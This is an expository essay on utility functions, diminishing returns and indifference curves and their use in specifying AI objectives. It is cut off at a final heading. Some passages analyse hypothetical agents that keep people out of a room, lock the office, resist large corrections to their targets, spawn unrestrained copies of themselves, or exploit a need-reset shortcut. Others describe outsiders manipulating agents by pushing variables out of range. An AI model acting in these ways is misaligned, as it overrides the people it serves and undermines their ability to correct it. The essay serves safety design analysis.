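# Diminishing returns, concave utility and indifference curves as tools for specifying AI preferences

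## Utility, indifference curves and diminishing returns in economics

In economics, a utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Economists use these functions to describe how people choose among goods, and usually assume that the more of a good someone has, the less utility another unit adds. Indifference curves show the same preferences on a graph, where each curve joins the combinations of two goods that a person likes equally. Some AI researchers now propose specifying the goals of artificial agents in this form, so that an agent with several objectives balances them instead of pushing one to an extreme. These tools are more than a century old, and for much of that time economists disagreed about what the utility numbers mean. That disagreement is relevant again when a machine has to maximise those numbers.

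Take bread and milk. Someone who would choose four slices and four glasses over two slices and two glasses prefers the first combination. Someone who would as soon have either is indifferent between them. If a person can compare any two combinations, if the comparisons never run in a circle, and if tiny changes in a combination never make its place in the ranking jump, then a utility function can stand in for the whole ranking. One simple candidate adds the square root of the number of slices to the square root of the number of glasses:

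U = √bread + √milk

Four slices and four glasses score 2 + 2 = 4. Nine slices and one glass also score 4, and so do one slice and nine glasses, so all three combinations are on the same indifference curve.

Marginal utility is the utility that one more unit adds, given how much there is already. If utility is the square root of the number of slices of bread, the second slice adds 0.41, the fifth adds 0.24 and the tenth adds 0.16. This function is concave, meaning that each further unit adds no more than the one before.

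The marginal rate of substitution is the amount of one good that a person would give up for one more unit of the other. It equals the ratio of the two marginal utilities, which for this function is the square root of the ratio of milk to bread. A person with one slice and nine glasses would give up milk at a rate of three glasses per slice. At four slices and four glasses the rate is one glass per slice, and at nine slices and one glass it is a third of a glass. These rates hold only for small exchanges. The person with nine glasses would give up only about 2.3 of them for a whole second slice, because bread becomes less scarce and milk more scarce during the exchange.

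Hicks (1939), in *Value and Capital*, used this rate to explain what a shopper buys. The best affordable combination is one at which the marginal rate of substitution equals the ratio of the prices. Suppose a slice costs half as much as a glass. A shopper with four of each could give up a glass and buy two slices for the same money, but would need only about one slice to make up for the loss. The shopper therefore gains by swapping glasses for bread until the rate has fallen to half a glass per slice, which happens at four slices for every glass.

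The older meaning of "diminishing returns" concerns production, where each added unit of input yields less additional output. One baker with one oven might make 100 loaves a day, while a second adds 60 and a third adds 20, because they spend part of the day waiting for the oven. Measuring this decline doesn't require knowing how much people value bread. AI researchers who write of diminishing returns in an objective usually mean falling marginal utility, and the phrase has that sense from here on.

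### From measurable satisfaction to a ranking

In 1854 the German economist Hermann Heinrich Gossen wrote that each further unit of a good satisfies less, and that a person spends best when the last coin spent on each good brings the same utility. Jevons made a similar case in England in 1871, in *The Theory of Political Economy*. He wrote that a pound of bread a day saves a person from starvation, a second pound keeps him in comparative plenty, and a third begins to be superfluous. He also imagined dividing a day's food into ten parts and removing them one by one. Losing the first part does hardly any harm, losing the second is distinctly felt, and further losses are increasingly serious until the person is close to starving.

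Jevons distinguished the total utility of a good from its "final degree of utility", the rate at which utility rises with the last small addition. This rate is the derivative du/dx, which economists now call marginal utility. People would die without water, but they place almost no value on it because they have so much that the last quart adds almost no utility. Jevons thought some wants fade more than others. The final degree of utility of food or water can fall to zero, and too much water can do harm, but he saw hardly any limit to the desire for articles of taste, science or curiosity once something had excited it.

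Carl Menger in Vienna and Léon Walras in Lausanne reached the same theory at about the same time, and according to Econlib, the three worked completely independently. Walras defined *rareté* (scarcity) as the intensity of the last need that a quantity of a good satisfies. *Leon Walras* (Hicks, 1934) equates it with marginal utility.

In *Mathematical Psychics*, Francis Ysidro Edgeworth (1881) studied bargains, so he needed to consider two quantities at once. He imagined Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday, with wages on one axis and labour on the other. Through any proposed contract he drew a "line of indifference" for each man, the direction in which a very small change would leave that man exactly as well off. Any small change that falls between the two lines, on the side both men favour, benefits both, so they keep renegotiating. They stop where the lines coincide and the men's preferred directions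 are opposite.

Edgeworth assumed that utility exists as a quantity and derived indifference curves from it. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto instead started from the curves. In a note reproduced in *Pareto's Contribution to Utility Theory*, he treats them as the facts and derives his theory of equilibrium from them without using utility. Hicks and Allen (1934) explained in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* that, as a result, a person's successive positions, from worse to better, could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or equally 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and no choice the person makes could show that one series is right and the other wrong.

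The same tastes can have falling marginal utility under one function and rising marginal utility under another, as the bread and milk example shows. Raising the function above to the fourth power turns every score of 4 into 256 and every score of 5 into 625, but leaves the ranking unchanged. If milk stays at four glasses while bread rises from 4 slices to 9 and then to 16, the original function gives 4, 5 and 6, so each extra slice adds an average of 0.2 over the first stretch and 0.14 over the second. The new function gives 256, 625 and 1,296, so each extra slice adds an average of about 74 and then 96. The marginal rate of substitution is the same under both functions. At four slices and four glasses, for example, it is one glass per slice.

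Utility of this kind is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. With cardinal utility, the differences between the numbers matter too, so we can say that the step from A to B is twice the step from B to C. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Hicks and Allen set out to rebuild the theory of demand on ordinal utility alone. They replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, and diminishing marginal utility with the condition that indifference curves bend towards the origin, so that each further slice of bread is worth less milk than the one before. The two conditions are not equivalent because, as Hicks pointed out, extra bread may also lower the marginal utility of milk. If such cross-effects are large enough, the curve can bend the wrong way even though the marginal utility of each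 good is falling. Hicks thought this "a very queer case", but a possible one.

He argued only that economists can explain what happens in markets without measurable utility, and so do better to leave it out. He added that anyone with other grounds for believing in a quantity of satisfaction was free to keep believing in it.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied choices among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. They showed that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet certain conditions, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, names three of these conditions: completeness (the person can compare any two lotteries), transitivity (a person who prefers A to B and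 B to C also prefers A to C) and continuity (a small enough change in probabilities doesn't reverse a strict preference). The theorem also needs a fourth, independence, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never reverses the order between them.

Two utility functions that rank every certain combination the same way can rank gambles differently. Suppose a person has four glasses of milk and can choose either nine slices for certain or a coin toss that gives four slices on heads and sixteen on tails. Someone who maximises the expected value of the square-root function is indifferent, since both options have an expected utility of 5. Someone who maximises the expected value of the fourth-power version takes the toss, which averages 776 against 625 for the nine slices. Choices among gambles therefore determine a utility function except for its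 zero and unit, which makes it cardinal.

Whether such a function also measures how intensely a person wants things is a separate question. In *Measuring Utility*, Moscati says that the dispute over what von Neumann and Morgenstern's function measured led economists in the 1950s to a looser idea of measurement, which required only that relations among the numbers represent relations among the things measured. He is also wary of telling the whole history as a contest between ordinal and cardinal utility. In *On the Notion of Measurement in Utility Theory* (2011), he argues that Jevons, Menger and Walras belong to neither camp, because they took measuring something to mean finding its ratio to a unit, as with length.

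### Specifying an AI system's preferences

Designers of AI systems also assign numbers to outcomes, mostly under names other than utility. Naudé treats objective, value and reward functions as equivalents of the utility function, and loss functions as equivalents with the sign reversed, because the system minimises them.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. After each action, a reward function returns a number. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected total of these numbers, usually with later rewards counting for less. A designer might give a cleaning robot 1 point for every spot it removes and subtract 0.1 for every unit of electricity it uses. The designer has then, perhaps without noticing, fixed the marginal rate of substitution at ten units of electricity per spot, however dirty the floor is and however low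 the battery.

Rewards are cardinal in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Training aims to maximise average reward over chance events, so the gaps between rewards affect behaviour as well as their order. A designer who reshapes the numbers can therefore change what the robot does even if the ranking of risk-free outcomes stays the same. It also matters whether the designer applies the curve to each step or to the total. If four steps each earn 1 point, taking the square root of each step's reward and adding the results gives 4, while taking the square root of the total gives 2. Even a well-chosen function does not settle what the trained agent will pursue, because training can instil habits that earned reward in the training environment but lead the agent to pursue something else outside it.

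Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models often learn the reward from people. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a separate model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. In the usual version, based on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer the first answer. A gap of 0 corresponds to 50%, 1 to 73% and 2 to 88%.

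Reward models thus turn ordinal data into cardinal scores. People only compare answers, and the gap between two answers' scores depends on how consistently people prefer one to the other. Consistency is an unreliable guide to how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, while people may split evenly between two pieces of medical advice even when one is dangerous, so the spelling mistake produces the larger gap.

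Most systems have more than one objective, but an ordinary learning algorithm needs a single number to maximise. Scalarisation combines several scores into one. Suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and another scores 5 for each. Adding the scores gives both answers 10. Adding their square roots gives the first answer 4 and the second 4.47, so the balanced answer ranks higher. Either formula specifies how much safety the designer will give up for more helpfulness at every level of both, and so defines an indifference map.

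Economists have played a small part in applying their tools to this problem. Naudé wrote in 2023 that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend without causing harm, had drawn mostly computer scientists, programmers and philosophers. Much of the explicit borrowing from economics is recent. In 2025, Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, set out a research agenda for training AI systems on concave utility functions, with target ranges for some objectives and diminishing returns for the others. Researchers at Google and the London School of Economics work on a narrower piece of the problem, how to transform reward-model scores before a language model trains on them. They use economic utility theory to choose the curve for that transformation.

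## Diminishing marginal utility and satiation in a single objective

Even with a single objective, a designer has to decide how much each additional unit is worth. If an agent makes paperclips for an office and earns one point per clip, its utility is linear, U = x, where x is the number of clips it has made. The millionth clip is then worth as much as the first.

Under logarithmic utility, U = ln x, equal percentage increases are equally valuable. Going from 1 clip to 10 adds about 2.3, and so does going from 1 billion to 10 billion. Each extra clip adds less utility than the last, but total utility has no upper limit. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a designer who wants utility to be finite at zero clips can use ln(1 + x), which is 0 there.

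The logarithm belongs to a family of power functions:

U = (x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

Here γ (gamma) is any positive number except 1, and as it approaches 1 the formula approaches ln x. Marginal utility is x^(−γ), so γ sets how fast it falls. Each time the number of clips doubles, marginal utility drops by 29% if γ is 0.5, by 50% under the logarithm, and by 75% if γ is 2. The square root from the bread and milk example is the case γ = 0.5, shifted and rescaled. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, for instance, the formula becomes 1 − 1/x, which never reaches 1. Economists call this family constant relative risk aversion because γ also measures how cautious a person is about gambling a given share of their wealth, and that caution is the same whether they are rich or poor.

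The bounded exponential, U = 1 − e^(−x/k), approaches its ceiling much faster. It reaches 63% of its ceiling at x = k and 95% at x = 3k. A hard cap, U = min(x, k), rises in a straight line to k and then stays flat. A designer can also choose a target T and penalise the squared distance from it, U = −(x − T)². Of these curves, only the squared penalty can represent Jevons's observation that too much water can do harm.

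The table gives the utility that the 1st, 10th and 101st clip add, with k and T both set to 10.

| Curve | Formula | 1st clip | 10th clip | 101st clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | ln x | infinite | 0.105 | 0.00995 |
| Shifted logarithmic | ln(1 + x) | 0.693 | 0.095 | 0.00985 |
| Power, γ = 0.5 | 2(√x − 1) | 2 | 0.325 | 0.0998 |
| Power, γ = 2 | 1 − 1/x | infinite | 0.0111 | 0.000099 |
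| Bounded exponential | 1 − e^(−x/10) | 0.095 | 0.039 | 0.0000043 |
| Hard cap | min(x, 10) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared penalty | −(x − 10)² | 19 | 1 | −181 |

Each row's unit of utility is arbitrary, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. Under the shifted logarithm, marginal utility falls quickly at first and then slowly. The 10th clip is worth 14% as much as the first, and the 101st is still worth 1/70 as much. Under the bounded exponential, the 10th clip is worth 41% as much as the first, but the 101st is worth only about 1/22,000 as much. A designer who expects the agent to operate far beyond the intended quantity should care more about the last column than about the curve's shape near the start.

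Economists often require a utility function to meet the Inada conditions, named after Ken-Ichi Inada, who stated them in the 1960s for production in models of economic growth. Writing U′(x) for marginal utility, they are:

U′(x) → ∞ as x → 0

U′(x) → 0 as x → ∞

For every positive γ, the power family's marginal utility grows without bound as x approaches zero and falls toward zero as x grows. The same is true of ln x. Linear utility has neither property. The shifted logarithm and the bounded exponential lack the first, because their marginal utility at zero is finite (1 and 1/k, respectively). The squared penalty lacks both, because its marginal utility is 2T at zero and decreases without bound as x grows.

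If an agent has several objectives, the first condition keeps it from letting any of them run down to zero, because the first small amount of a missing good is worth more per unit than anything else. This protection can be too strong when γ is 1 or more, because zero then has a utility of minus infinity. If every available option carries some small chance of ending at zero, they all have an expected utility of minus infinity and the agent cannot rank them. The second condition makes the value of each further clip negligible in the long run but leaves it positive at every finite number, so an agent with nothing else to do would keep making clips.

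### Targets for needs, diminishing returns for resources

In his research agenda, Pihlakas assigns different curves to different kinds of objective. A person can have too much food, warmth or social contact, so for these needs he proposes homeostatic objectives, which have a target and penalise both shortage and excess. The name comes from homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps its temperature or hydration within a healthy range. For open-ended instrumental objectives, such as accumulating money, he proposes a curve with diminishing returns and no upper limit.

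He makes this division because people can accumulate resources but cannot satisfy most needs in advance. For example, they can save money for next year, but they cannot eat a month's meals today. Pihlakas also stresses that excess harms the need itself, apart from any side effects elsewhere. He therefore wants agents to actively avoid excess, which is a stricter requirement than optimising less hard.

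In his simplest formula, the agent loses w × (target − actual)² for each need, where w is a weight. The score is at most zero and can fall without limit, so needs tend to override resources. An agent six units short of a target with a weight of 1 loses 36. To make up for that with a logarithmic resource, it would have to multiply its holdings by e^36, or about 4 million billion.

The priority can reverse when a resource runs low. Under the power function with γ = 2, holdings of 0.01 have a utility of −99, which is worse than being nine units off a target. Pihlakas leaves this as an open problem. He wants the curve to stay concave below zero because concavity makes an agent balance its objectives, but he accepts that a badly chosen curve could let a shortage of money dominate the agent's needs and cause the runaway behaviour he is trying to prevent.

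Whether a designer should penalise excess depends on whether it does harm (a room that is too hot) or merely goes unused (a full pantry). In 2011 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin modelled an animal's behaviour as an attempt to reduce its "drive", the gap between its internal state and an ideal one. Their version is two-sided, meaning that it counts excess as well as unmet need. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) contrasts it with a one-sided version that counts only unmet need, because a sated animal would not try to make itself hungry again. With a target of 10 and a stock of 12, the two-sided squared penalty is 4, so an agent would gain by destroying two units. The one-sided penalty is zero, so the agent would leave the surplus alone.

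### The hormetic proposal

Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, derive upper limits from falling marginal utility itself. They argue that if marginal utility keeps falling after it reaches zero, repeated actions follow the pattern toxicologists call hormesis, in which a small dose helps and a large one harms. As an example of hormesis, they cite an analysis of 12 observational studies that associated up to 600 ml of coffee a day with a lower risk of depression, and larger amounts with a higher risk.

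Suppose the marginal utility of paperclips is 10 − 2n after n clips. Total utility is then 10n − n², which peaks at 5 clips and returns to zero at 10. Since 10n − n² = 25 − (n − 5)², this linear fall in marginal utility gives the same utility function as a squared penalty for missing a target of 5 clips, plus a constant of 25.

The proposal also accounts for timing. Someone who eats a whole pizza at once enjoys each slice less than the one before, but the appetite recovers if the slices are hours apart. Henry and colleagues model this recovery with a theory by the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit, in which a pleasant experience sets off a short positive response followed by a weaker but longer negative one. If the action is repeated often, the negative responses build up faster than they fade. They simulate this with equations that pharmacologists use for repeated doses of a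 drug. In their default settings, the signal behind the positive response loses half its strength in about 35 minutes, while the signal behind the negative response takes nearly three hours to do so.

They then apply the model to an agent that supplies an office of ten people. In one scenario, the office needs a steady 0.015 clips a minute, roughly one an hour. Total utility peaks at that rate and falls to zero at about 0.025 a minute, which they call the hormetic limit. In the other, the office needs a single batch of five clips, and the hormetic limit is about 12.

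The researchers set both peaks by adjusting one parameter, the level at which the negative response reaches half its maximum strength, until the curve peaked at the quantity the office needed. The model therefore turns a judgement about how many paperclips are enough into an upper limit, but the researchers offer no independent evidence that an office stops benefiting at 12 clips. The limit is also loose, because every clip after the fifth reduces total utility, and by the twelfth the surplus has cancelled the benefit of the first five. Henry and colleagues treat the gap between five and 12 clips as a safety margin for an agent that aims at the peak.

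They ultimately want to build a database of such curves. People would set the parameters for a few familiar actions, and the agent would estimate the parameters for a new action from similar known ones, asking a person when there are none. In the peer-reviewed version, Henry (2025) describes the approach as an additional safeguard that does not fully guarantee safety. Some combinations of parameters produce a curve that never turns negative and therefore sets no limit. The model also needs data on how quickly human emotional responses fade, which researchers know little about. Both versions demonstrate the approach by simulating the utility curve, and neither includes a trained agent that follows it.

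### Whether a satisfied agent stops

Pihlakas expects a homeostatic agent to rest once all its objectives are close enough to their targets. Such an agent would stop making paperclips, but it might not stop acting, because it can seldom be certain that it has met its targets or that they will stay met.

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if the office receives at least 100 clips and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that is 99.9% sure of success has an expected utility of 0.999. If recounting the clips raises the probability to 99.99%, expected utility rises by 0.0009, and a further check that raises it to 99.999% adds 0.00009. These gains shrink but never reach zero. If checking is free, the agent keeps recounting, and it also gains by making spare clips in case some are faulty or by locking the box. The cap removes the value of clips beyond the hundredth, but expected utility is still linear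 in the probability of success.

A squared penalty has the same weakness. Let X be the uncertain outcome, μ its mean and σ² its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The distance from the target splits into two parts, X − T = (X − μ) + (μ − T). On squaring this and taking the average, the cross term disappears, because X − μ averages zero. What remains is:

E[−(X − T)²] = −(μ − T)² − σ²

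When utility is the negative squared distance from a target, an agent that hits the target on average still loses utility to variance. If it keeps a room at 21°C on average, with a standard deviation of one degree, its expected utility is −1. Cutting the standard deviation to a tenth of a degree raises that to −0.01, and a hundredth raises it to −0.0001. Much of the variation in a room comes from people opening doors and windows, so the agent gains by keeping people out. Pihlakas often speaks of target ranges, which help somewhat. If any temperature between 20 and 22 degrees carries no penalty, small fluctuations no longer matter, but the agent still gains by making the temperature less likely to leave the range.

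People who want to change the setting can also disturb the system. Pihlakas expects homeostatic agents to accept correction more easily, because each change matters less to them. Under a squared penalty, this is true of small corrections. An agent that still evaluates outcomes by the old target loses 0.25 if someone moves the temperature by half a degree, but 25 if they move it by five degrees, so it has much more reason to resist the larger correction.

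The usual reply is that effort must carry a penalty. Suppose each check on the paperclips removes nine tenths of the remaining chance of failure and subtracts 0.001 from the agent's utility. Going from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009, so the check is worth making. The next check gains only 0.0009, which is less than the penalty, so the agent stops. The penalty has to cover impact as well as effort, because a drastic action such as locking everyone out of the office might take less energy than counting the clips again. Pihlakas would include low impact and human autonomy among the agent's objectives. He also wants diminishing returns on safety measures, so that an agent doesn't use unlimited resources confirming that it is safe.

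Critics also object that an aversion to effort may not restrain an agent that wants exactly 100 clips in a bin. An agent that finds every action slightly unpleasant won't build a fortress around the bin, but it might rent a server and run a copy of itself without the aversion, which would then work tirelessly. Pihlakas answers that the original agent is responsible for whatever the copy does, so the copy's work still counts against it, and that no powerful agent should have a single objective. He also points out that an order for 100 clips rarely means that they must stay in the bin forever. Rewarding delivery instead of possession would remove the reason to guard them afterwards. However, an agent counts the copy's effort and side effects as its own only if the designer includes them in its utility function. Pihlakas presents homeostasis as only one of several necessary properties.

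How easily an agent can satisfy its needs also affects whether it learns a task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, the agents earned points for reducing three internal needs. Each need started at 0.5, and the agents' drive was the sum of the squares of the needs, so it started at 0.75. At each step, the agents earned points equal to the fall in drive, so their total over an episode was the starting drive minus the final drive, which could not exceed 0.75. Agents that could also press a button to reset all three needs to zero learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without the button.

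Those agents had failed to learn, and their actions stayed close to random rather than maximising their reward. An episode that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75, while on each of 200 sampled layouts Metoyer found a route to the goal that earned at least 1.46, even with the button available. In one setting, the agents learned the task in 1 run out of 20 without a penalty for pressing the button, in 3 with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. A cap limits how much an agent can collect by a shortcut, but in this case the agents needed a large enough penalty on the shortcut to learn the task.

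### Badly set targets and manipulation

A homeostatic objective requires the designer to choose a target as well as a weight, and Pihlakas concedes that a bad choice can do serious damage. The agent may neglect or harm what it is supposed to look after. It may also damage objectives with correct targets while trying to reach an unattainable one. Suppose someone enters 35 degrees instead of 21 for a building that can't get warmer than 25. The agent is then always at least ten degrees short, and narrowing the gap from ten degrees to nine would reduce the squared penalty by 19. It will run the heating at full power and sacrifice air quality or the electricity budget for any fraction of a degree. With a logarithmic objective, the agent would at least come to place little value on further warming as the temperature rose.

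Outsiders can exploit the same steepness. Pihlakas warns that they could steer the agent by pushing a variable far out of its range or creating a danger that the agent has to avert. Someone who wants a building's control system to cut the power to one floor could open the windows on another in winter. Losing another degree lowers the agent's utility by 3 when the temperature is one degree below target, and by 21 when it is ten degrees below. The further the temperature has fallen, the more the agent will sacrifice on its other objectives to prevent the loss of another degree.

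Pihlakas compares his formula to regression, where statisticians fit a line by minimising squared errors and have long had a similar problem with extreme data points. One of their remedies, the Huber loss, is quadratic near the target and linear further out. If the switch comes at three degrees, each further degree adds 6 to the penalty. This keeps the utility function concave and limits an outsider's leverage, but the agent will also respond less urgently to a real emergency. Capping the penalty would limit the leverage further, but once the temperature had passed the point where the cap applied, a small improvement would gain the agent nothing, and it might give up on the need in the worst state.

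## From weighted sums to convex indifference curves

An agent with several objectives needs a rule for how much gain on one makes up for a loss on another. The simplest is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective's score by a fixed weight and adds the results. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that most studies training language models on several objectives combine the rewards into one number, and that fixed weights are one of the methods they use.

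Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, call preferences represented by a weighted sum a "constant tradeoff". If utility is v₁x + v₂y, every indifference curve is a straight line with a marginal rate of substitution of v₁/v₂. The two objectives are then perfect substitutes, which replace each other at a fixed rate. That suits identical paperclips from two suppliers, but for helpfulness and safety it implies that enough extra helpfulness makes up for any loss of safety. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to weighted sums because they assume that values can always compensate for one another. Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, likewise accepts plain addition only for perfect substitutes. In one of his test environments, an agent has to collect both gold and silver coins, and scores poorly if it pursues one at the expense of the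 other.

### Dividing ten hours between two objectives

The goods in an economic model can be intangible. Osborne and Rubinstein mention the attention a person gives to two projects. Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between two objectives, and an hour yields 1.0 unit of the first or 0.9 units of the second. If its utility is x + y, where x and y are the units of each objective, spending all 10 hours on the first gives 10, an even split gives 9.5, and all 10 on the second gives 9. Each hour moved from the second objective to the first adds 0.1 to utility, however little the agent is achieving on the second, so it spends all 10 hours on the first. Economists call this a corner solution, because the choice is at one end of the possible range.

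If the two yields are swapped, the agent moves all 10 hours to the second objective. If they are equal, every split is equally good. Changing the weights has the same effect. With the original yields, raising the weight on the second objective from 1 to 1.12 makes an hour spent on it worth 1.008, and the agent stops working on the first. A modest error in a weight, or in the agent's estimate of what an hour achieves, can therefore switch all its hours from one objective to the other. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) gives sensitivity to the weights and neglect of some objectives as reasons not to rely on simple sums in language model training.

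Now suppose utility is ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y), and the agent assigns its hours one at a time. The first hour would add 0.69 if spent on the first objective and 0.64 if spent on the second, so it goes to the first. Another hour there would add only 0.41, so the next goes to the second objective. The agent keeps alternating and ends with five hours on each. If it can divide hours into any fraction, the best split is about 5.06 hours on the first objective and 4.94 on the second. Swapping the yields reverses this split, which shifts less than seven minutes of work from the first objective to the second.

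The table shows how many of the 10 hours go to the first objective as the yield of the second changes. The first objective always yields 1.0 unit an hour.

| Yield of second objective per hour | x + y | ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y) | √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 4.95 | 4.76 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.06 | 5.26 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.50 | 6.67 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.50 | 9.09 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 9.52 |

Concave utility can still lead to a corner solution, as the last row shows. The shifted logarithm doesn't meet the first Inada condition, which requires infinite marginal utility at zero, so a sufficiently unproductive objective gets no time. The square root meets the condition, so both objectives always get some time if the designer has included them in the sum.

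### Equal marginal utility per hour

The balanced answers in the table follow from one rule. Let an hour yield a units of the first objective and b units of the second, and let u(x) and v(y) be their utilities. If the agent moves a very short time ε from the first objective to the second, it loses ε × a × u′(x) and gains ε × b × v′(y). While these amounts differ, it can do better by moving time one way or the other. At the best split, then, as long as both objectives get some time:

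a × u′(x) = b × v′(y)

Each side is the marginal utility of an hour. In the logarithmic example, with h hours on the first objective, the rule becomes:

1 / (1 + h) = 0.9 / (1 + 0.9(10 − h))

Multiplying out gives 10 − 0.9h = 0.9 + 0.9h, so h = 9.1/1.8, or about 5.06. At that point, more time on either objective would add utility at a rate of 0.165 per hour. This applies Gossen's advice about the last coin to hours.

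Under this rule, changing the weights still changes how the agent divides its time, but gradually rather than all at once. If the designer doubles the weight on the first objective, the left side of the equation doubles and the agent's time on that objective rises from 5.06 to 7.07 hours.

### Convex preferences and quasi-concave utility

Economists can describe a taste for balance without mentioning marginal utility. Preferences are convex if, whenever a person likes combination A at least as much as B, they also like every mixture of the two at least as much as B. Osborne and Rubinstein motivate this with the idea that if a change is an improvement, going part of the way should be one too. Preferences are strictly convex if, in the same comparison, every mixture of two different combinations is strictly better than B. A weighted sum satisfies only the weaker condition and doesn't rule out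 corners, because a mixture of two equally good combinations is exactly as good as either.

Adding concave functions gives a concave function, and concave utility always gives convex preferences. If A is at least as good as B, and λ is the share of A in the mixture, then:

U(mixture) ≥ λU(A) + (1 − λ)U(B) ≥ U(B)

The first step is the definition of concavity, and the second holds because U(A) is at least U(B).

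Convex indifference curves don't require a concave utility function. They require only that a mixture of two combinations never scores below the worse of the two, a property called quasi-concavity. The product xy has this property. For example, one unit of the first good and nine of the second score 9, as do nine and one, while five of each score 25. But xy is not concave, because when both quantities rise together from 0 to 1 to 2, the product goes from 0 to 1 to 4, so the second step adds more than the first. The square root of xy ranks every combination in the same order and is concave.

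Some convex preferences can't be represented by a concave utility function. Suppose someone always treats two goods as perfect substitutes, but at a rate that changes as they become better off. Their indifference curves are straight lines that aren't parallel, and no concave function can represent them. Rockafellar (2022), in *Variational Analysis of Preference Relations and Their Utility Representations*, traces the search for the exact conditions under which a concave function exists back to Bruno de Finetti in 1949. He proves that one exists over any closed, bounded range of positive quantities if the preferences are smooth enough and their indifference curves bend at every point. Among these functions there is a least concave one, unique except for its zero and unit, which Rockafellar suggests economists could treat as a cardinal utility. Designers also have a practical reason to want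 a concave function, because it makes the best choice easier to compute.

### Adding up separate utilities

Designers usually score each objective separately and add the scores, which leaves them much less freedom. *On Debreu-Koopmans Theorem for Additively Decomposed Quasiconvex Functions with Applications* (Lara, 2026) restates a result by the economists Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans. In terms of utility, if a sum of separate functions is quasi-concave, at most one of them can be non-concave. If one is, all the others must be strictly concave to make up for it.

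Two exceptions are enough to break convexity. Under x² + y², ten units of either good alone score 100, but five of each score only 50. Preferences can still be convex with one exception, as in e^x + ln y, where the marginal utility of x rises with x. The combinations (0, 5.57) and (1, 1) both score about 2.72, and the point halfway between them scores 2.84. These preferences are convex for all positive quantities, yet someone who held them and divided 10 units between the two goods would choose less than 0.0001 of a unit of y. Convexity ensures that mixing two equally good combinations never produces a worse one, but it doesn't guarantee a balanced split.

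The theorem also helps explain why an agent with capped homeostatic penalties might give up on the need that is furthest from its target. Suppose a heating system can either keep one room on target and leave another 10 degrees too cold, or leave both rooms five degrees too cold. Squared penalties total 100 in the first case and 50 in the second, so the agent heats both rooms equally. With the Huber loss, which becomes linear after three degrees, the totals are 51 and 42, and the agent makes the same choice. If the penalty instead stops growing at three degrees, the totals are 9 and 18, so the agent leaves one room 10 degrees too cold. The capped penalty makes the utility for each room non-concave, and the theorem allows only one such exception.

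Lara proves a weaker result. If each part of the sum is quasi-concave and has a best value, moving in a straight line towards the overall ideal never lowers the total. The agent with capped penalties would therefore never object to extra heat that brought both rooms proportionally closer to their targets. This result is little help when scarce heat forces the agent to choose between rooms.

### Increasing returns in production

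Concave utility over outputs may not produce balance if each additional hour produces more than the last. Suppose output is the cube of the hours spent on an objective and utility is the square root of output. Spending h hours then gives a utility of h^1.5. Spending all 10 hours on one objective gives a total utility of 31.6, while splitting them evenly between two gives 22.4.

The even split satisfies the equal-marginal rule, since more time on either objective would add utility at a rate of 3.35 per hour, but it is the worst split. Once the agent moves a few minutes to one objective, further time there adds more utility and time on the other adds less, so the agent keeps shifting time in the same direction. The rule identifies a best split only if the marginal utility of an hour on an objective falls as the agent spends more hours on it. That depends on both how hours turn into output and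 how output turns into utility.

A more strongly curved utility function can make an even split optimal again. If output is hours to the power p and utility is output to the power s, utility is hours to the power p × s, and an even split is best only when p × s is below 1. For cubic output, s must therefore be below one third. If utility is instead ln(1 + output), the best allocation of time under cubic output depends on the total hours available. An agent with two hours gets more utility from specialising (2.20 against 1.39), while an agent with 10 gets more from splitting them evenly (9.67 against 6.91).

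Start-up time has a similar effect. If each of two objectives needs four hours of preparation before it yields one unit an hour, 10 hours produce either six units of one objective or one unit of each. Under square-root utility, pursuing only one objective is better, with a total utility of 2.45 rather than 2.

An agent that specialises each day can still serve both objectives over time. If the designer applies the square root to total output over two days, the agent with cubic output scores highest, at 63.2, by spending one day on each objective. It scores 44.7 if it spends both days on the same objective and 31.6 if it splits each day evenly. If the designer instead applies the square root to each day's output and adds the results, spending both days on one objective also scores 63.2, so the agent has no reason to switch.

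Diminishing returns in production can lead an agent to divide its time between two objectives even when it maximises a plain sum. If output is the square root of hours on the first objective and 0.9 times the square root of hours on the second, an agent with 10 hours that maximises the sum of the two outputs, x + y, spends 5.52 hours on the first and 4.48 on the second. Weighted sums lead to corners, where all the time goes to one objective, when returns in production are constant or increasing.

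### Compromises that fixed weights miss

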